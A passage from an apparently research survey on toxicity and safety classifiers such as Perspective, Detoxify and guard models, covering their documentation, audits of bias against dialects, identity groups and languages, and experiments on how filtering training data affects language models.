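Users of Perspective could not easily tell which model had produced a score. Rieder and Skop found a named release, TOXICITY@6, from August 2018. But when Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores in 2026, the service provided no version identifier, so they recorded the time of each query. Jigsaw had announced model updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce every change there. Later re-scoring showed how much the results could shift.

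Jigsaw still deserves credit for publishing a model card for the English toxicity model, as well as some unflattering results. The card used a format that Google researchers had helped to devise, though Rieder and Skop found no public cards for the other models. Lees and colleagues tested their model on about 2 million sentences built from templates in 12 languages, and reported that it handled Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" badly. When a harmless sentence containing one of these words was compared with a toxic sentence without it, the model rated the toxic sentence as more toxic no more than half the time. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw was open about them. Outsiders have had much less to examine in its closed competitors, which have attracted less criticism.

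### Detoxify

Most of Detoxify's documentation is on one page, the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, which is one of the three Detoxify models. The card lists the competition, source of comments and underlying language model for each of the three. It gives test scores of 0.986 for the Wikipedia model and 0.936 for the Civil Comments model. These scores can't be compared directly because the competitions used different measures, and only the Civil Comments score includes a penalty for bias related to identity terms.

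The card also reproduces Jigsaw's rating scale and describes a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "that is somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Under this wording, a comment must meet both conditions, whereas the instructions that Rieder and Skop quote require only one. Jigsaw may have used different wording for different datasets, but a developer who relied on the card alone would not learn that some raters had received looser instructions.

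The card also gives no maximum input length, suggested threshold, false positive rate or information about the raters beyond their number (up to ten per comment). Unitary trained the multilingual model partly on translations of the English comments. It lists seven languages for the model but gives one score for all of them together.

Users can download and keep Detoxify's weights, so they avoid Perspective's problem of a model that changes without notice. But Unitary warns that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from its own library, and recommends the library. A reader who finds only "we used Detoxify" in a paper cannot tell which of the three models was used or whether it came from Hugging Face or the library.

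The terms of use also change along the chain. Wikipedia's comments are under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0) that requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. The Detoxify copy on Hugging Face is under an Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement. The law is unsettled on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training text. Unitary's card does not mention this question, and a company that checked only the last licence in the chain would miss it.

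### Moral classifiers and guard models

The ETHICS classifier predicts whether ordinary people would judge a described action to be wrong, which is a narrower construct than any toxicity tool measures. Its published accuracy applies to the benchmark's written scenarios, but Hendrycks and colleagues used it on game commands such as "I take lamp.", which lack the context needed to tell whether taking the lamp is theft. Developers cannot use the benchmark score to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong about sentences like these.

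Delphi poses a different problem because it replies in words. A developer who wanted to use it as a reward would have to decide how many points to deduct for "rude" compared with "wrong", and Delphi's American raters never made that comparison.

Users of guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can write the list of harms themselves, so the model's name is not enough to identify what was measured. If one team's list includes medical advice and another's does not, the two teams could run the same weights on the same responses and publish different safety rates. A reader would need both prompts to find out why. Teams using Qwen3Guard must also decide whether responses given its middle label, "controversial", count as safe.

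### Whether the stated uses include filtering and reward

Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation and against judging people's character from their comments. Conversation AI explains that the models make too many errors for the first use. For machine learning researchers who want to remove toxic text from a dataset, the notes copied from Perspective's documentation recommend a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. A developer who saw only the uses to avoid might conclude that Jigsaw advised against this filtering, since it is also fully automated.

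Jigsaw also knew about the practice. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product there, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, but she did not say which models.

The advice about thresholds applied only to Perspective's scores. The Dolma team used a threshold of 0.4 and the DataComp team used 0.1, but with other classifiers, whose scores may mean something different. The reasoning behind the advice still applies, because a lower threshold on any of these classifiers removes more harmless text.

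Unitary intends Detoxify for research, for further training on carefully constructed datasets "that reflect real world demographics", and for helping moderators find harmful content faster. DataComp used it to filter image captions for research, which arguably fits the first of these uses. "Research purposes" is a broad term that excludes very few uses in this field.

Neither Unitary's card nor the copied notes mention using the scores as a reward. A developer who wants to do so would most need to know how the classifier behaves on text written to get a good score. Its makers tested it on comments by people who mostly weren't trying to get one. Lees and colleagues came closest to testing this by disguising words with substitute characters, such as "4" for "a", and every model they tested got worse as the disguise increased.

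### How typical these gaps are

Studies of Hugging Face suggest that many models have less documentation than Detoxify. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated machine-readable lists of the components and documentation of models on the site. Almost every model had basic identifying information. The largest gaps were in information from model cards, including training datasets, limitations, safety and responsible use. According to the study, a field can also be filled in without containing anything useful.

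Smaller studies that read the cards have found higher rates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found that 12, or two-thirds, discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. That probably overestimates the rate for Hugging Face as a whole, because the 18 cards had a median length of 1,038.5 words, against 451 for all the models in the most-downloaded group.

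None of these studies looked at toxicity or safety classifiers separately, so they do not show whether the makers of such models are more careful than others. They also measure whether a topic appears, not whether the information is correct. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' performance and found only a weak positive correlation, so a thorough card is poor evidence of a good model.

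Cards also tend to describe each model in isolation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises earlier research on documentation, including a study that proposed adding standard fields for model versions and attribution. These fields would help later users trace a classifier's provenance, but would help less with a model like the Dolma filter, which Soldaini and colleagues described in a paper about a corpus.

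### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues drew on Perspective's failures to list ten requirements for any replacement. The first five in the table are technical, and the other five concern governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind each result, and give every release a citable version | Nobody could repeat or compare results reliably |
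| Validity | State the construct, the conditions in which the tool works and where it stops working | The construct was too vague |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation | It misread reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far annotators agree | Scores did not correspond to agreement |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately | Performance was uneven across languages |
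| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and outside any one company's control, and never let it both label training data and grade the resulting models | Researchers depended on one company and evaluated models in a circle |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data, annotation instructions and annotator demographics to audit | Nobody outside could explain the biases |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements | Averaging hid disagreement |
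| Accountability | Have independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publish the findings and fixes | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding across institutions | The service closes because one funder withdrew |

They conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. In their view, Detoxify fails on validity because it inherits Jigsaw's construct. OpenAI's moderation service fails on both, because its list of 13 categories is fixed and the model may change while its name stays the same. Open-weight guard models fall short on reproducibility when nobody tracks the prompts.

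Hartmann and colleagues base this conclusion on a brief discussion of a few well-known tools, and they did not test any classifier against their list. The Apertus filters, which they do not discuss, are closer to being reproducible than most. A later user can see from the Apertus team's rule for labelling a text as toxic how the team sorted the data, but the rule does not define what the classifier measures.

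The two requirements are also among the easiest to meet. A careful team could meet much of the validity requirement by writing a few pages, and open-source developers already have a model for the other. In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, every task has a version number that contributors raise whenever a change affects results. Contextuality and transparency are harder because they involve collecting personal details about speakers, targets and annotators, some of whom belong to the groups most exposed to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy but do not resolve it, and they do not estimate what a successor would cost.

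### Whether users act on documentation

Better documentation would change little if users ignored it, and the use of Detoxify is some evidence that they do. Unitary warns that the models flag profanity whatever its intent, and that this could create bias against "already vulnerable minority groups". Hugging Face still counted 74,822 downloads of one Detoxify model in a month. We cannot tell from this count how many of those users read the warning, or whether they tested for the problem and decided to accept it.

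The 4chan study appears to have mixed up which competition's data Detoxify was trained on. This is better evidence of inattention, because Unitary's model card has a table showing which competition each model came from.

Some guidance does reach later users. The copied notes suggest that social scientists try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.7 became so familiar that a GitHub user asked about applying it to Detoxify. Jigsaw may only have been recording what researchers already did. A number is easier to act on than a general warning about bias, but people can also apply it to classifiers it wasn't meant for. A card that gave the false positive rate for African-American English at a threshold of 0.7 would make the warning equally concrete, and a developer could compare that rate with the rate for other text before filtering.

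A warning also reaches only those who use the classifier directly. The model card for *offline safety toxic bert*, a copy of a Detoxify model that someone other than Unitary uploaded to Hugging Face, repeats Unitary's text about bias. People who download a corpus filtered with Detoxify don't get this card, so they depend on the corpus's makers to name the classifier and pass on its limits.

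## Audits on fixed text: who and what gets flagged

Anyone who can run a classifier can try to measure its false positive rate for a dialect if its makers haven't published one. An auditor collects texts, records each one's group, dialect or language, runs one or more classifiers on all of them, and compares how often each classifier flags each group's texts. Because every classifier scores the same texts, differences in their flag rates come from the classifiers and their thresholds.

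Differences between groups are harder to interpret. If a classifier flags 8% of sentences about women and 5% of sentences about men, it may be biased, or the sentences about women may contain more abuse. Auditors can tell these explanations apart by writing sentences that differ in a single word, translating the same text into another language, or asking people whether the flagged texts are harmful. Without such a check, an audit can show that a filter removes more of one group's text, but not that the extra removals are mistakes.

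### Identity terms and dialect

Some of the earliest evidence came from Jigsaw, where Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because they named an identity, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. Outsiders had noticed something similar. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* includes Perspective scores from August 2017 that tended to rise as a sentence gained more identity words. When the same researchers, writing in 2020, queried Perspective again, the scores for their original examples had improved, but other common kinds of sentence still produced false positives and false negatives.

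In 2019, Sap and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports their finding that several large hate-speech datasets linked features of African-American English with toxicity, and that classifiers trained on those datasets learned this link and applied it to harmless text.

Ghimire tested toxic-bert, the Detoxify model trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African-American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005. The median toxicity score for the African-American English tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority with high scores pulled up the average.

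Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but nobody read them. Some probably contained real insults, and others may have contained friendly swearing, which Detoxify also scores as toxic. The dialect labels also came from another model. The comparison shows a large gap in scores, but it doesn't give the false positive rate for either dialect. Matched sentences would be a cleaner test, and Ghimire built an interactive tool that includes some, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". In another pair, a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90, so a moderator using a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the second.

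### Seven systems on the same web pages

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining filters with guard models on 102,727 English web documents from Common Crawl. The researchers looked for sentences that mention someone's gender or region of origin. They found some by matching words such as nationalities and gender terms. For sentences that named a person, they looked up the person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

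Two of the four filters are word lists. The Shutterstock list, which C4's makers used, contains sexual vocabulary, and the Hatebase list consists mainly of racist and misogynist slurs. The other two filters are Dolma's fastText toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The three guard models, each with roughly 8 billion parameters, are Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which other researchers released with the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. The team counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

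The team compared groups using the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
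| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The Shutterstock list and the three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and flagged women more often than men. The Dolma classifier and the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard flagged 18.9% of non-binary mentions, about the same share as for men, and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, a smaller share than for men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups, which is broader than their figures support.

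These percentages cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a filter is to delete a web sentence about a transgender person. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about group A, 77 of them because of the sexual word list, and 1,000 about group B, 480 of them because of that list. The list's share of flagged sentences is higher for group A (77%, against 48% for group B), but it removes a larger share of all the sentences about group B (4.8%, against 0.77% for group A). The team had another 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged, but left them out of the group comparison.

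This problem is less severe for the guard models, which were not used to choose the sentences. But their rates still apply only to text that a filter had flagged, often because of a sexual word. Pornographic sites commonly use words for transgender people as labels, so part of the gap may come from sexual content rather than the mention of a transgender person.

The figures are also inconsistent with the description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any group would total at least 100%, but for men they total about 77%. Either the team calculated the rates on different sentences from the ones it describes, or it used different thresholds to build the set. The percentages are best treated as approximate.

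The most extreme results are for regions. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central America, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences, and the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. The regional comparison uses only 9,975 sentences across 17 regions, and the team included any region with at least 50 sentences. It seems implausible that 99% of varied sentences about Central America would contain a sexual word, even among sentences that some filter had already flagged. A few pages repeating similar adverts could produce such a figure. The team's confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so a hundred nearly identical sentences from one page would count as a hundred separate observations.

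### How far the systems agree

Two classifiers that rarely flag anything will agree on most sentences even if they never flag the same one. Stranisci and colleagues therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means that two systems agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed less with both, at 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock list, a simple list of sexual words, agreed with these two guard models more than Llama Guard did, with a kappa of about 0.50 for each. The Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT agreed only weakly with every guard model.

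Some of the disagreement arises because the systems are meant to detect different things. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guard model labelled 3,921 to 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way groups are represented. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics and sexual content.

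The team describes these sentences as harms that the filters miss, which assumes that the guard models were right. Developers built guard models for chats, but the team gave them each web sentence as if a user had typed it. A sentence about downloading cracked software might be a risky request in a chat but ordinary text on a web page. Even high agreement would not prove the guard models right, since two models can make the same mistakes.

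Toxicity classifiers also differ in which sentences they flag. In an experiment accompanying their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on web sentences that name a person. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that the fastText classifier flagged. Perspective and the fastText classifier were both trained on Jigsaw's labels, yet the fastText classifier flagged almost six times as many sentences. A developer therefore cannot predict from the source of a classifier's labels how much text it will remove, or which text.

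### What human readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics undergraduates interning on the project to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guard models flagged.

Some of the flags are plainly mistakes. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which one student wanted to keep as health information. Whether other flags are mistakes depends on what the reader values. All three guard models flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, and a student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. Students wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information and 54 for their political viewpoints. They disagreed about adverts for sex work, marking 41 sentences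 for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

The figure of about nine in ten mistaken deletions can't be applied to a real corpus, because the team deliberately chose extra sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. Obvious abuse, which most systems would flag and most readers would remove, is therefore probably underrepresented. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, rather than whether it was toxic. A reader might reasonably call a sentence offensive and still want a language model to learn from it.

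Two students from the same field cannot represent everyone the text might affect. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46 because both chose to keep most sentences and would often have agreed by chance. Their answers are still evidence that the systems flag many borderline sentences that readers would keep. Estimating the error rate for a whole corpus would require a random sample of the deletions and more readers.

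### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment avoids the main problem with the group comparisons above because it measures losses as a share of all mentions, flagged or not. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them using a database of 10.8 million people from Wikidata. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They ran seven filters and counted how many mentions each removed.

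Two of the seven were quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted collection. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained both with a method used for GPT-3, one to favour text like Wikipedia and the other to favour text like OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The first row of the table gives the average number of mentions per sample, and the other rows give the percentage removed.

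| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
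| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The fastText classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. In the other audit, the Dolma classifier's rates among already flagged sentences were nearly the same for women and men, at 25.5% and 23.5%. The two results can both be correct. If filters flag sentences about women more often, comparing only flagged sentences will hide part of the difference. The audits also identified women and men in different ways, which could explain some of the gap between their results.

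All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of every group's mentions, so even a threefold difference in removal rates barely changes the corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.4% after the fastText classifier. The OpenWebText quality filter raised their share to 24.7% because it removed mentions of men at a higher rate, but it also removed about 9,100 mentions of women per sample, compared with about 240 for the fastText classifier. Quality filters are far more likely than toxicity filters to remove a mention of a woman, even though they look better when judged only by women's share of the remaining mentions.

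The filters also removed women in some occupations more than others, which the averages don't show. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors most often, although this was not one of the five most common occupations for Western women in the samples. Among post-colonial women, those who worked as models were similarly overrepresented in what was removed. Much of the gender gap may therefore come from sexual content, which some developers want to remove. A developer who wants to remove pornography but keep biographies of adult performers would need a more precise tool than any of these.

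Stranisci and Hardmeier's two quality filters, each trained on 100,000 documents, are only examples of the type. They removed 11% to 45% of mentions, and a different cut-off would have changed those figures. The experiment also covers only people well known enough to have an entry in the database, so it leaves out private individuals and groups mentioned without a name.

The quality filters increased the share of sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia filter had the same effect to a smaller degree. A team that relies on quality filtering to remove toxic text could end up with a higher concentration of it.

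Quality filters can also respond to how a page is written or laid out. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look more like Wikipedia articles. The classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu rejected about 7% of the tested documents in their original form but accepted them after reformatting. If formatting alone can get a page accepted, people who write informally may have their text rejected for reasons unrelated to its content.

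*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 terms. Annotators judged every sentence harmless, and 33 volunteers checked a sample, so any flag counts as a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the Dolma classifier flagged 7.81% of the sentences and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some sentences with milder terms such as "throw shade" and "drag family" scored just as high. Both terms are drag slang, which has roots in African-American and Latine communities.

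The HateBERT result looks very different from the 0.1% in the web audit, partly because the texts differ. Veloso and colleagues also used a different model, a version of HateBERT that other researchers had trained further on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A reader who sees only "HateBERT" in a paper could easily apply one model's error rate to the other.

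Although the Dolma classifier has a lower false positive rate, it caught only 29% of the harmful sentences in another test set built by Veloso and colleagues, which contains 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. Detoxify caught 55% and the ToxiGen version of HateBERT caught 80%. Based on the reported precision figures, the three classifiers wrongly flagged about 6%, 13% and 31% of the harmless sentences, respectively. On this test, the classifiers that caught more abuse also flagged more harmless slang.

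Veloso and colleagues then asked which of Dolma's filters might explain why a language model handles queer slang badly. For each slang term, they compared the filters' scores with how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma could predict sentences containing it. The model was significantly worse at predicting sentences with terms that the quality filter scored low, but its performance had no significant correlation with the toxicity scores. They suggest that quality filters may be responsible for the lack of queer slang in training data, and that toxicity classifiers probably are not.

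The correlation could also arise because slang that is far from standard written English both receives a low quality score and is hard to predict, even if the filter removed none of it. Veloso and colleagues present their conclusion as a suggestion for further research, which seems right. That conclusion is consistent with Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters remove far more text, but neither study counted how many sentences of queer slang each filter deleted from Dolma.

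### The same text in different languages

Translation lets auditors compare languages while keeping the meaning roughly constant. Nogara and colleagues scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries with Perspective. The median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To test whether the German tweets were simply ruder, they translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations.

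Translation software might soften insults and so make the English versions look less toxic. To check this, Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles, although encyclopaedia entries are rarely abusive in any language. The gap was largest for tweets with high German scores, which filters are most likely to remove. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation.

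A handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, also accounted for more than 10% of all the German scores. Nogara and colleagues could not link these values to particular words or to letters such as "ü". They suspect a fault in the model, but without access to it they could not find the cause.

A smaller test suggests that languages other than German are also affected. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 English hate-speech sentences into five languages and found that average Perspective scores were higher in German and Portuguese. In Portuguese, 34 of the sentences scored higher than in English. A single threshold would therefore catch more abuse in Portuguese than in English. The higher scores were not false alarms, because all 50 sentences were toxic.

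Classifiers can also miss abuse. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that detection remains uneven across scripts, dialects and languages with little training data. Mixed languages and unusual spelling make detection even harder. Perspective can also score German text too low. Nogara and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding well-known antisemitic codes to messages substantially lowered their scores. Raising the threshold for German would reduce false alarms on ordinary tweets but let more of this coded abuse through.

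Any audit result for Perspective applies only to the version the auditors tested. Hartmann and colleagues cite a re-scoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which a later version of the service labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, so a dataset filtered with Perspective in 2019 may have a different bias from the one they measured.

### Whether a later system inherits the bias

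Audits on fixed text measure what a classifier would flag, but not how those flags would affect another system. A filter might remove three times as many mentions of women as of men and still leave over 99% of both, which could be enough for a language model to learn from. Another filter might remove little text, but include in it most of the corpus's examples of a rare dialect. The percentage of text removed does not distinguish these cases.

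The order of filters also matters, because a toxicity filter's mistake on a page has no effect if a quality filter has already discarded that page. Later training can restore some of what filtering removed, or make the loss worse.

Finding out whether a bias carries over requires training models that differ only in the filter and comparing how they treat the groups concerned.

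## Training experiments: what filtering does to the resulting model

In the basic experiment, researchers train one language model on the full corpus and an otherwise identical one on the text the classifier keeps. They compare how often each model writes toxic text, how well it does on ordinary tasks, and how well it handles text by or about the groups concerned. Filtering removes particular texts and also makes the corpus smaller. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, can separate these effects. If it gets worse by as much as the filtered model, the cause is the smaller corpus rather than which texts the classifier removed.

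Few teams have trained all three models, because each is expensive to train. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, already proposed studying whether biases in the models that select training data have side effects on the language model.

Most of these experiments measure how well a model handles a kind of text by its loss, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. Some report perplexity, which is the same information on another scale:

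perplexity = e^(loss per token).

A rise of 0.69 in the loss doubles the perplexity.

### Toxic output, by score and by human judgement

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data processed about as much text as the standard one, but from a smaller set of documents.

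The team also tested an output filter, which checks the model's text without changing the model. The model produces up to four continuations, and the filter returns the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passes. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
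|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Training text filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Training text filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Standard, with output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Filtered at 0.05, with output filter | 8% | 1% |

The output filter on its own lowered the scores more than removing 78% of the training documents did.

Perspective both selected the training text and graded the results, the circular practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. Welbl and colleagues therefore also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setup. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so the methods did make the output less toxic.

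After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This is expected, because false positives make up a larger share of high scores once real toxicity becomes rare. Among continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model filtered at 0.05, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower the score might mostly teach the model not to mention gay people.

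Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested milder thresholds on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They also trained a model on C4 with an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Before testing toxicity detection and question answering, they fine-tuned each model on examples of the task. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

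| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

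Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone building a moderation tool from them. The toxic output figures come from Perspective, without human raters. They may overstate the drop in toxicity if the filtered models score lower partly because they mention fewer identities, or understate it if most of the remaining high scores are false alarms.

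The filter in the 0.9 row is closest to current practice. It removed 5.1% of the data, about as much as Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed for Apertus (5%) or the Dolma filter removed (5.5–7.3%). If those classifiers behave like Perspective, filters of this strength make a model slightly less toxic and reduce its skill very little.

### Skills lost with the removed text

Neither team trained a model on a randomly reduced corpus, but Welbl and colleagues did train a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, on all of C4. Its overall loss was about the same as that of the large model filtered at 0.05. The filtered model had a lower loss than the smaller one on the documents that Perspective rated least toxic (2.47 against 2.55), but a much higher loss on the most toxic documents (3.52 against 2.91). General weakness therefore doesn't fully explain the filtered model's difficulty with toxic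 text.

The filtered model was also weaker in general. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the standard model. Human raters still found its sentences about as grammatical and comprehensible as the standard model's.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses they measured in question answering may come from having less training data. Their experiments with quality filters suggest that less data need not lower the scores, since a filter that kept only 46% of C4 improved question answering by 0.7% on average. But a quality filter is meant to discard the least useful text, so this result doesn't show how removing text at random would affect the scores. The quality filters also raised toxic output by 7% to 11%.

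How much removing text harms a model may also depend on how long the model trains. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a small sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, after many passes over it. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full collection of Common Crawl text (240 trillion tokens), unfiltered training would overtake filtered training at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Their result casts doubt on whether filtering always improves a model's skills. But they tested filters for language, repetition and quality and did not measure toxicity, so the result doesn't settle whether toxic text should be kept.

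### Text by and about minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2 medium, an already trained model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words during generation, and the fourth picked the least toxic of ten outputs. All four relied on Jigsaw's Civil Comments labels.

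The team tested the models on harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalents in what they call White-aligned English, and harmless tweets containing identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, one of the two steering methods, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. GeDi, the other, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 before detoxification to nearly 400 at the strongest setting shown.

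A comparison by crowd-workers shows more about how the output reads than a ratio of 400 does. They saw the first half of a tweet and chose between a continuation by the original GPT-2 and one by a detoxified model. The detoxified models did worse on African-American English prompts in fluency, style and keeping to the topic. Crowd-workers preferred GeDi's continuations for keeping to the topic only half as often on these prompts as on White-aligned ones.

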